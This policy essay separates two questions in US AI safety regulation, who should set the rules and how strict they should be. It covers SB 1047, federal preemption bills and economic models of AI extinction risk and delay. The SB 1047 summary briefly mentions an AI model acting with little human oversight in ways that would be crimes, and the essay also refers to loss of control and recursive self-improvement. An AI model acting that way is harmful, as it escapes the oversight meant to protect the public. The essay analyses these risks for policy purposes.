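# Who Should Set AI Safety Standards and What the Standards Should Be: Two Separate Questions

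## The two questions in the debate over AI safety rules

A government that wants to reduce the risks of advanced AI faces two questions: who should write the rules, and what the rules should require. American politicians, companies and researchers have tended to argue about both at once. They were already doing so in 2024, when California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Some critics of SB 1047 said that the federal government, not a state, should regulate the subject. Others said that the bill was a bad or premature rule, an objection that would apply whoever enacted it. Many made both arguments.

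Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill for frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model fell within the law if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. Most of this is what people in AI safety mean by catastrophe: harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse, from misuse of an AI system or from loss of control over it. (A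 $500 million cyberattack would be bad, but it falls well short of that.)

Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol, redacted where necessary, that committed the company to particular tests. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. The attorney general could sue for damages and court orders. Violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety also carried penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing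 power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million.

### What the critics objected to

OpenAI (2024) made the purest version of the federal argument in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. The company wrote that weapons risks are a matter of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise to handle them, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread that expertise thinner. It also warned of a "patchwork" of state laws, but said it supported the bill's aim of safe development. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the bill's new state board only to object to state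 bodies being in charge of them. But it also predicted that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, which is an unspecific complaint about the bill's content.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to the bill's content. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm...*, Li (2024) argued that developers cannot foresee every misuse of their models and so should not be liable for it. She thought that a mandatory "kill switch" would deter people from building on openly released models, that students and academics would suffer most, and that the bill's threshold was arbitrary. Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, raised several of the same points the next day in a letter that House Science Committee Democrats (2024) posted. Her main argument was that the bill was premature because it relied on safety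 tests and standards that nobody had yet developed. She also thought it focused on hypothetical dangers at the expense of demonstrable ones such as discrimination and misinformation. She hardly defended federal authority, beyond noting that her committee had jurisdiction over AI.

Parts of these criticisms fit the final bill poorly. The text that passed three weeks later limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, which excludes copies that other people have downloaded and run. It required developers to "consider" outside guidance, whereas Lofgren had read the bill as requiring them to adhere to it. Her point about timing still holds. The bill required "reasonable care", and a company can't easily know whether it has met that standard when there is no accepted way to test for the danger. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and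 Klaus, 2024), published after the veto, describes supporters' partial answer that ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care, so the bill mostly spelled out how to meet an existing duty.

Other opponents combined the two objections. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the requirements were "premature, and would duplicate the federal efforts". These problems need different fixes, because a premature requirement would also be premature in federal law, whereas a duplicated one may be fine once one of the two governments withdraws. In the *Los Angeles Times*, Paul Lekas, who handles public policy for a software trade association, also used both arguments. He wrote that the bill set near-impossible standards and that oversight would work best at the federal level because no state could muster the resources.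 Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, took the opposite side in the same newspaper and addressed both arguments. He wrote that cyberattacks and bioweapons were already illegal but the law lacked a way to prevent the harm beforehand, and that few people expected Congress to supply one.

The threat of companies leaving is harder to classify, but it seems to be a drawback of strict rules in general, not just of state rules. Lofgren warned that developers might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California, and leaving one state is easier than leaving the country. But Last pointed out that the bill covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters, so a company could escape it only by giving up Californian customers. Lofgren's own example was Meta's decision to keep a model out of Europe, a far larger market than California. The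 size of the threat still depends partly on how large a market the rule-maker governs.

Newsom separated the two questions more clearly than most of the people lobbying him. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, dated 29 September, Newsom (2024) rejected the view that California has no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He vetoed the bill because of its content, arguing that it selected models by size and cost, even though small specialised models might prove as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a system was working in a high-risk setting.

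### Sorting the disagreement

The jurisdictional question is whether a state, a national government, the European Union or an international body should set a standard. The substantive question is what the standard should require, and how strictly. One way to tell which question an objection is about is to imagine Congress enacting California's SB 1047 word for word. That would resolve OpenAI's worry about a patchwork of state laws, but not Li's worry about liability for other people's misuse.

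The same test applies to the premises behind the dispute. In *All Eyes on Sacramento*, written while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, Kohler (2024) listed three premises on which supporters and opponents disagreed, and a fourth in the background.

- Do frontier models pose a catastrophic risk? This is substantive. It concerns what the models can do, and the answer is the same in Sacramento and Washington.
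- If they do, is the federal government likely to act sufficiently and in time? This is jurisdictional, with a substantive term inside it, because nobody can say whether federal action is "sufficient" without some idea of how much protection is enough.
- Would a different approach, such as regulating misuse, work better? This is substantive.
- Should society "self-insure", that is, accept some risk of catastrophe for the sake of AI's benefits? This is substantive too, and it is the trade-off at the centre of any decision about strictness.

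Only one of the four is about who decides, and it is more a forecast about Congress than a principle of federalism. Someone who favoured SB 1047 because Congress was slow should lose interest in a state law once Congress passes a good one. Wiener himself held this view. Kohler reports that he would have welcomed strong federal legislation that displaced his bill, and the bill included a clause saying it would not apply where federal law preempted it. OpenAI's position had a different basis. If national security is in principle a federal responsibility, a state should stay out even while Congress does nothing.

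### Every combination has its proposal

People have argued for every combination of who should make the rules and how strict the rules should be, so a view on the first question doesn't settle the second. In the table, "strict" means the law can bar a developer from releasing a model, and "light" means it mostly requires disclosure, or requires less than that.

| | Strict | Light |
|---|---|---|
| State | SB 1047, California (2024) | SB 53, California (2025) |
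| Federal | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) and MONITOR Act (2026) | Anthropic's draft bill (2026) |

Partly in response to the fight over the strict state bill, legislators turned to lighter ones that moved towards transparency and away from liability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill all called for large developers to publish their safety protocols.

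In the federal row, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as the strongest proposal so far. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, models would have to meet government-set safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release of an advanced model. The light federal entry is a draft that the AI developer Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers before it leaked in October 2026. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Hashim is a critic, and others may read the draft more favorably, but it is clearly at the lighter end.

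The table's two columns are crude. The FRONTIER Act, a third federal bill, falls somewhere between them because it would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards. The table also omits how a federal law would affect state laws already in force, which matters a great deal in the American debate.

### Preemption, floors, ceilings and moratoriums

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt a whole field, only certain topics, or nothing. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would have preempted only certain topics. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favoured the bill, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, but generally left states their authority over how people deploy and use AI.

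A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, while a ceiling is a federal rule that they may not exceed. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for a floor, in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted binding federal standards that states would remain free to add to. The same safety test can be either a floor or a ceiling. If Congress required every frontier developer to run the test, California could still demand a second one unless Congress also forbade states to go further. The developer's duty under federal law would be the same either way.

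A moratorium bans state AI laws for a set period, with or without a federal rule in their place. In 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee worked on a ten-year version. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that it would have bound any state that wanted money from a federal broadband programme. Although a moratorium formally addresses only who may regulate AI, one without a federal rule also determines what standards apply while it lasts, because developers face no new AI-specific standards from anyone.

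### From the veto to December 2026

After the veto in September 2024, the states turned to transparency bills, and Republicans in Congress tried to stop them. The Senate dropped the moratorium in July 2025, but in November Republican lawmakers were again circulating preemption language (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). The next federal attempt was the Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that appeared on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Obernolte and Trahan introduced its successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen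 Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). On 19 November, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the outline of what became the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues report, Congress had three serious frontier bills before it: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. None of them preempts stronger state laws, and none has passed.

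### Three things that "separate" can mean

People who say that the two questions are separate may be making any of three claims, and these need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that an answer to one question does not logically imply an answer to the other. A single coherent counterexample is enough to refute an implication, and the debate has produced several. Newsom accepted a state role but rejected the state's bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but still judged it harmful on balance because it would preempt so much state law. Both positions are coherent, whether or not they are correct, so the logical claim looks safe, and legal texts can only add more examples.

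A stronger claim is that one can judge the merits of a standard before choosing the rule-maker. Much of the work does seem possible in that order. Kohler and Klaus asked opponents of regulation to state how severe, likely and imminent they expect the harms to be, and asked supporters to state how far they would burden the development of models. Both sides can answer without naming a government. But the claim fails to the extent that the same text would do more good, or cost more, under one government than another. If OpenAI was right about federal expertise, a federal reviewer would catch weapons risks that a state reviewer would miss, and an identical requirement would do more good as federal law. Estimating such differences requires economic theory and measurements of compliance costs. If they are small compared with the stakes of the standard itself, it is reasonable to judge the standard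 first and adjust afterwards.

The most demanding claim is the political one, that legislators can decide the two questions in separate steps. It can be false even if the other two claims are true, because preemption is something to bargain with. Companies that want a single national rule may accept a stricter one to get it, and safety advocates may give up state laws for a federal standard they think is strong enough. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September was worried about a bad version of this trade, in which Congress would remove strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". Deciding the standard first would leave its supporters with less reason to concede preemption later, and supporters of preemption know this. But between July and December 2026, the FRONTIER Act lost its override of state law and kept a power to stop dangerous models, so one part can evidently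 change without the other, at least in a bill that has not had to pass. The history of earlier technologies is better evidence because it includes laws that passed. Polls and the recorded positions of politicians and companies are also relevant. If people change their minds about who should decide whenever the expected strictness changes, legislators will struggle to decide the two questions separately.

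## Economic models of the trade-off between innovation and catastrophe

Most economic models of AI risk include a population, a technology that could make people richer or kill them, and an imaginary planner who decides for everyone how much of it to use. Because they include no government, they are a fair test of how well one can answer the question of what the standards should be before settling who sets them.

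### The break-even test

A safety standard has a yearly cost, C, made up of what companies spend on complying and the value of any innovation that the standard slows or prevents. In return it cuts the yearly probability of a catastrophe by some amount, Δp. If the catastrophe would cause a loss L, the standard is worth having when

Δp × L > C

The break-even risk reduction is therefore C / L, the smallest cut in the yearly probability that would justify the cost.

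L consists mostly of deaths, which economists convert into money using the value of a statistical life. If a million people would each pay $13 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death, so a statistical life is worth $13 million to them. US agencies use figures of roughly this size when they write safety rules.

Suppose that a standard costs the United States $30 billion a year, about 0.1% of its output, and that the country has 340 million people. If the catastrophe would kill one million of them, L is $13 trillion, at $13 million a life, and the break-even is about 0.23 percentage points a year. If it would kill everyone, L is about $4,400 trillion and the break-even is about 7 in a million. The standard costs each American about $88 a year, which is the value of avoiding a 7-in-a-million chance of death at the same $13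 million a life. This example counts only American costs and lives, and a state or an international body would count different ones.

The first break-even is demanding, because the standard would have to prevent a million-death catastrophe about once every 430 years on average. In the second case, preventing one extinction every 150,000 years would be enough. The same standard could not realistically break even on smaller harms alone, since it would have to stop sixty cyberattacks a year of the $500 million size that SB 1047 covered. The case for an expensive standard therefore depends almost entirely on the largest disasters, and people who disagree about whether AI could cause them will disagree about the standard even if they agree about everything else.

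Nobody knows the probabilities, but the test partly avoids this problem because it requires only a judgment about whether the risk reduction exceeds a particular number. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. A 5% risk spread evenly over twenty years (an arbitrary period) is about 0.25% a year. A $30 billion standard would then justify its cost by removing about one part in 370 of the risk. Someone who puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in a million should reject the same standard, because the reduction needed to justify it is larger than the entire risk.

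The rest of the objection still holds, though. No experiment could show whether a rule cuts a yearly probability by 7 in a million, so the advocate of almost any rule can assert that it does. Applying the test only once also reveals little about how strict a standard should be. Two standards may both pass, and the stricter one may still be a waste of money. The right comparison is between each version of a standard and the next stricter one. In the extinction case, a change that raises a standard's cost from $30 billion to $60 billion a year has to cut the yearly probability of extinction by a further 7 in a million.

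In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis of this kind already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They criticize a common argument from longtermism, the view that the welfare of the vast number of people who might live in the future should dominate today's decisions. They think this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, so a democratic government cannot base its catastrophe policy on it. The $30 billion example fits their point because it gives future people no weight. Counting one future person for every living one would halve the break-even in the extinction case to between 3 and 4 in a million, but that difference would change few people's verdict on a rule.

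### How much risk faster growth could justify

The break-even test treats lost innovation as a sum of money. That is too crude if AI might multiply incomes several times over, because a dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model around this problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that AI raises economic growth to a rate g of 10% a year, and that each year of using it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society chooses T, the number of years to run the AI. Consumption per person then rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, the model assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors enjoy the new level of consumption forever.

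One more year of AI brings a gain in consumption at rate g and a probability δ of losing everything. The planner should carry on until the two balance, which happens when

v(c) = g / δ

v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in multiples of a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is usually valued at about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v starts at about 6. With δ at 1%, g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v reaches 10. With δ at 2%, g/δ is 5, which v already exceeds, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones describes both values of δ as "completely made up", and the decision on whether to use the AI at all changes somewhere between them.

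How long the value of life, v, takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With γ = 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and v rises with the logarithm of consumption. Raising v by 4 then takes a 55-fold increase in consumption, or 40 years of AI-driven growth, and the planner accepts a 33% chance of extinction over that time. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, so v reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57%. That takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. With γ = 3, it takes 2.4 years and carries a 2% chance.

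The gap arises because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never pass 7, however rich people become. Unlimited wealth would therefore raise utility by only one-sixth, while extinction would eliminate all of it.

Jones prefers values of γ above 1, as does much of the economics literature. He also finds it unappealing that with log utility a planner would accept any risk short of certain death in return for infinite consumption. His preference seems reasonable, but economists estimate γ from choices people make at ordinary incomes, and nobody has observed people fifty times richer than today's Americans. The model also implies that people with different levels of consumption should disagree about whether to start the AI. When γ = 2, someone with half of average US consumption has a v of 2.5 and would want to start the AI even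 at δ = 2%, where the average American would refuse.

### Longer lives and future people

Faster growth might also bring cures. Jones's second model allows for that by comparing two futures. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, growth is faster and the death rate may fall, but there is a single, immediate probability δ that everyone dies. The planner adopts AI if

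U(without AI) < (1 − δ) × U(with AI)

where U is total discounted well-being. The largest acceptable δ comes out as follows.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The 7.1% for infinite consumption with γ = 2 can be derived from the change in utility. Infinite wealth would raise utility from 6 to 7, a gain equal to one seventh of the new total. But with the future discounted at the model's rate, ordinary growth of 2% would deliver half of that gain anyway, so a planner should accept a risk of at most one fourteenth, or 7.1%.

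Halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk much more, from 4.9% to 29% at γ = 2. Longer lives and extinction are in the same units, as Jones puts it, and years of life don't lose their value the way extra income does. This is the strongest argument against strict rules in these models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

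In Jones's model, concern for future generations lowers the acceptable risk only if AI doesn't change the death rate. In that case, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate approaches zero, because an endless future is at stake and even infinite consumption adds only a finite amount of well-being to each year. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, since future people would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from a population that keeps growing because fewer people die. But Jones finds a smaller effect even with a fixed number of births. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles the number of people alive at any time, and a planner who simply adds up well-being would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange. Readers may well see this as a reason to distrust simply adding up well-being.

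Jones names two other limitations of the model. People in it are indifferent between a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many would consider extinction far worse, and they should accept less risk than the table allows. The model also leaves out safety work, so it doesn't include the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds a pause for safety research, and in the corrected version of its code, some pause is optimal in some cases.

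The second omission matters more for policy. A safety standard is rarely a choice between building AI now and never building it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI development as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and writes that the size of the risk depends on how companies build the technology and how societies govern it. A standard is meant to change δ, which the first two models hold constant.

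### Paying to lower the risk

In Jones's 2025 paper, the planner can spend money to reduce the risk. The paper again starts from the value of life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, that would justify spending around 5% of GDP a year if the money removed the whole risk. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

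Money will not remove the whole risk, so the model needs a link from spending to safety. Jones writes the risk after spending x as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

with population set to 1. The risk starts at δ₀, a fraction φ of it is removable, and α measures how well spending works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% over a decade, half of that is removable, and spending an entire year's GDP would get rid of half of the removable part. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then ran ten million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was tiny or spending barely worked.

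These numbers are hard to reconcile with the break-even test. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. Jones values the life that an average American will have left in a decade at about 120 years of consumption, so cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about 0.4 years, a quarter of the cost. The discrepancy seems to come from the units in the March 2025 version. The model treats the decade of spending as a single period and counts the consumption lost in it as one unit of income, but it counts the lives saved as about 120 single years' income. If the decade counts as ten years, then at a 1% risk the first dollar of safety spending returns about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is nothing. At a 5% risk, the lower of the two survey medians, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. So there is still a case for very large spending at the level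 of risk that AI researchers report, but not at the 1% that Jones chose to be conservative.

Under the same assumptions, if spending a whole year's GDP removes only half of the removable risk, a $30 billion standard would cut a 1% risk by about 3.5 in a million, half of the 7 in a million it needs to break even. The standard might do far better in practice, because Jones's formula treats the first billion dollars as barely more effective than the thousandth. A sensible regulator would begin with cheap measures that remove a lot of danger, such as stopping thieves from copying a model. But a very small break-even point doesn't by itself show that a given rule would reach it.

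*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reviews the wider literature on growth and existential risk and sets out a framework that covers a broader range of scenarios ("p(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe). The extra scenarios matter for a standard because Jones's models have only two outcomes, prosperity and extinction. In those models, a rule that prevents an attack that would kill a million people but does nothing about loss of control would have no value.

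### Learning as the technology spreads

In all of these models, society decides now, based on current guesses. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), instead models a society that learns over time. It divides the economy into sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that is more productive and improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology is dangerous. If a disaster strikes, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back to the old one.

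In the proofs that Acemoglu and Lensman publish in an appendix, a sector should adopt only if the damage it could suffer is below a threshold. In words, adoption makes sense when

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss

where μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate of disaster if it is, η is the chance that the sector is then stuck with it, and the loss is everything that being stuck would cost from then on. Take a sector that gains 2% of its output a year, with μ at 50%, λ at 2% and η at 50% (illustrative numbers). It should adopt if being stuck would cost less than four years of output. If calm years bring μ down to 10%, the limit rises to twenty years of output. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting where mistakes do least harm.

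Another result is that faster progress is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because being stuck with a more powerful technology is worse. A further result is that companies that don't bear all of the damage will adopt at the wrong pace, which is the standard economic reason for having a rule, whoever writes it.

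Learning from the absence of disasters takes too long when disasters are rare. In the example above, μ would take about 110 years without a disaster to fall from 50% to 10%. AI developers release new models every few months, and a safe year with one model is weak evidence about a stronger successor. Society can learn in time only from deliberate tests, and several of the disputed standards are meant to make companies run them.

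The economist Joshua Gans argues that while people are still learning what a technology does, making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand. His argument is persuasive for ordinary harms, because courts can wait for the facts. Liability works less well for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay $13 trillion in damages and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

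The usual argument against waiting for more evidence before setting a standard is that governments can repeal one that proves too strict, but nobody can reverse an extinction. A cautious rule therefore has some value simply because it keeps options open. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* holds that anyone who believes transformative AI is possible should find the case for preserving options overwhelming. The argument has force, but strict standards can also cause irreversible losses. A delayed cure comes too late for patients who die waiting for it, and a country that loses a technological lead may not regain it. An assessment of a cautious rule should therefore count these losses too, and one can try to estimate those that come from delay.

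### The price of Amodei's waiting period

In November 2026 Amodei outlined federal legislation that included a delay specific enough for its economic cost to be estimated. A frontier model with much greater capabilities than its predecessors could not be used to help build later frontier models for a set time after it was ready, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. An agency could lengthen the wait. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. As Amodei words it, the wait restricts only this use, so a company could meanwhile sell the model to hospitals or drug developers.

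Requiring a wait for each new AI model can delay overall AI progress by longer than the wait itself. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, a research group that favours a much longer slowdown, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is longer than a single wait because the waits add up over successive models, but it is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

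Jones's second model can be used to estimate how much a four-month delay would have to reduce extinction risk to be worthwhile. Suppose, with γ = 2, that AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% and halve the death rate, and that the delay postpones both effects. About 0.17% of the population, or 570,000 Americans, would die in those months who would otherwise have lived. Consumption would also be about 2.6% lower at every later date, though this matters little once people are very rich. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the probability of extinction by at least about 0.22 percentage points, once and for all. The deaths account for about three-quarters of that threshold. If AI brought growth but no medical gains, the threshold would be under 0.07 points.

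The objection about medical progress is weaker against a short delay than against never having AI. Under the same model and assumptions, a planner would accept a 29% risk of extinction to have AI rather than never have it, but only about a hundredth of that risk to have it four months sooner. The 570,000 deaths would still be a serious loss, though the figure may be too high or too low. It assumes that medicine improves as soon as the technology arrives, counts a death at 90 the same as a death at 30, and leaves out what doctors could do with existing models during the wait.

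Whether a four-month wait would reduce the risk by 0.22 percentage points depends on the size of the risk and how well people use the time. Anyone who accepts the rest of the calculation but puts the total risk below 0.2% should oppose the wait. If the total risk is 5%, the wait would have to remove about 1/23 of it, which is possible but not obvious.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, focuses on how well people use the time gained by delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. Each month that a model of a given strength is in the world carries risk, and so does moving up to a stronger one, however slowly the company does it. Slowing down therefore increases the first risk and leaves the second unchanged. The benefit of delay comes from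 safety research, which protects every later model, but nobody has measured how much protection a month of that research produces.

Gan then asks when a regulator could promise both a cap of about 1% on the monthly danger and a delay of no more than twelve months. In the paper's scenario, the final model without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work takes at least 17 months. The most dangerous stretch of development lasts 18 months at full speed, or 30 with the permitted delay. The two promises are therefore compatible only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

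One policy that comes close to this limit is to do safety research first and then follow the original development path. Computing power quadruples every year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and devote more of them to safety. At the lowest productivity of safety research for which this works, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose all the value of AI services over the first two years, and 13% of the value over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, they lose only 4.1% over five years under the version of the policy with the smallest loss.

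A fall from 75% to 8% would be hundreds of times larger than any break-even reduction in this section. But the 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgment, as Gan acknowledges, and a reader who starts from 5% cannot get a 67-point drop from any policy. The structure of the argument is more useful than the figures. A wait that companies spend making the next model stronger with slightly older tools would cost almost as much as one spent on safety work, but would reduce risk much less. That is a reason to attach conditions to a wait, such as a minimum share of computing power for safety work. Gan also draws on Nick Bostrom's 2026 work on when to develop superintelligence, in which a late pause can be worth more than an early one. Safety research may be more productive once there are stronger models to study, although waiting for them leaves people exposed in the meantime.

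Anthropic is already trying a smaller version on itself. It will wait 14 days before a new frontier model helps to build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), and has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait causes a 37-day delay, which on the calculation above would need to cut the risk by about 0.07 points to be worthwhile. Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The postponement may therefore have less effect than the 14-day wait, and a regulator who ranked the two measures by length could get the order wrong.

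### Rivals who do not wait

This assumes that a delay in one place delays development everywhere. If a less careful developer takes the lead instead, the delay may achieve nothing or increase the danger. Δp should therefore be the net change in risk. Suppose a delay cuts the risk from the companies that observe it by 1 percentage point but makes a rival 10 percentage points more likely to get there first. If the rival's version would be 10 percentage points more dangerous, the delay adds 0.1 × 10, or 1 percentage point, of expected risk, which cancels the benefit.

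People who agree that slowing down is valuable still disagree about these numbers. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's lead over its nearest rival at four to eight months, and thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's progress stopped entirely. A delay of three and a half to five months would use up much, and possibly all, of that lead. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. His September essay suggested that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. No lead is that long,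 so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development and a determined attempt at an international agreement.

Gan's model treats the rival as a fixed deadline, so it omits how the rival might respond. The rival might speed up if it sees a chance to overtake the leader, or slow down if it was hurrying mainly out of fear of the leader. Its response will depend partly on how many of the competing developers the rule binds. Unlike γ or the value of a statistical life, that number depends on which government makes the rule.

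## Theories of which level of government should decide, and when the choice changes the rules

Which government makes a rule affects, among other things, how many competing developers the rule binds. In the field of fiscal federalism, economists have spent decades studying which tasks belong to which level of government. They had schools, taxes and pollution in mind, but most of their reasoning also applies to frontier models, and none of it requires a view on how strict an AI safety standard should be.

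### When local choice is better

The usual starting point is the decentralization theorem, which the economist Wallace Oates set out in 1972. It applies when a public service or regulation affects only the people in one area and a central government could not provide it more cheaply. Letting each area choose its own level then leaves people at least as well off as imposing a single level on everyone. People in different places want different things and face different costs, so a single level will give some too much and others too little. Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, adds that the size of the gain depends on how much costs differ between places and how strongly demand responds to price.

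The cost of meeting the same standard can differ greatly from place to place. In 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency cut the arsenic it allowed in drinking water by 80% nationwide, and estimated that this would save 20 to 30 lives a year. Oates writes in *Environmental Federalism* that meeting the new limit would cost a large water district such as New York City less than $1 a year per household, but would cost very small rural districts more than $300. He thinks the rule may have made sense for the cities and wasted money in the countryside, where the same $300 would have improved health far more if spent on cancer screening.

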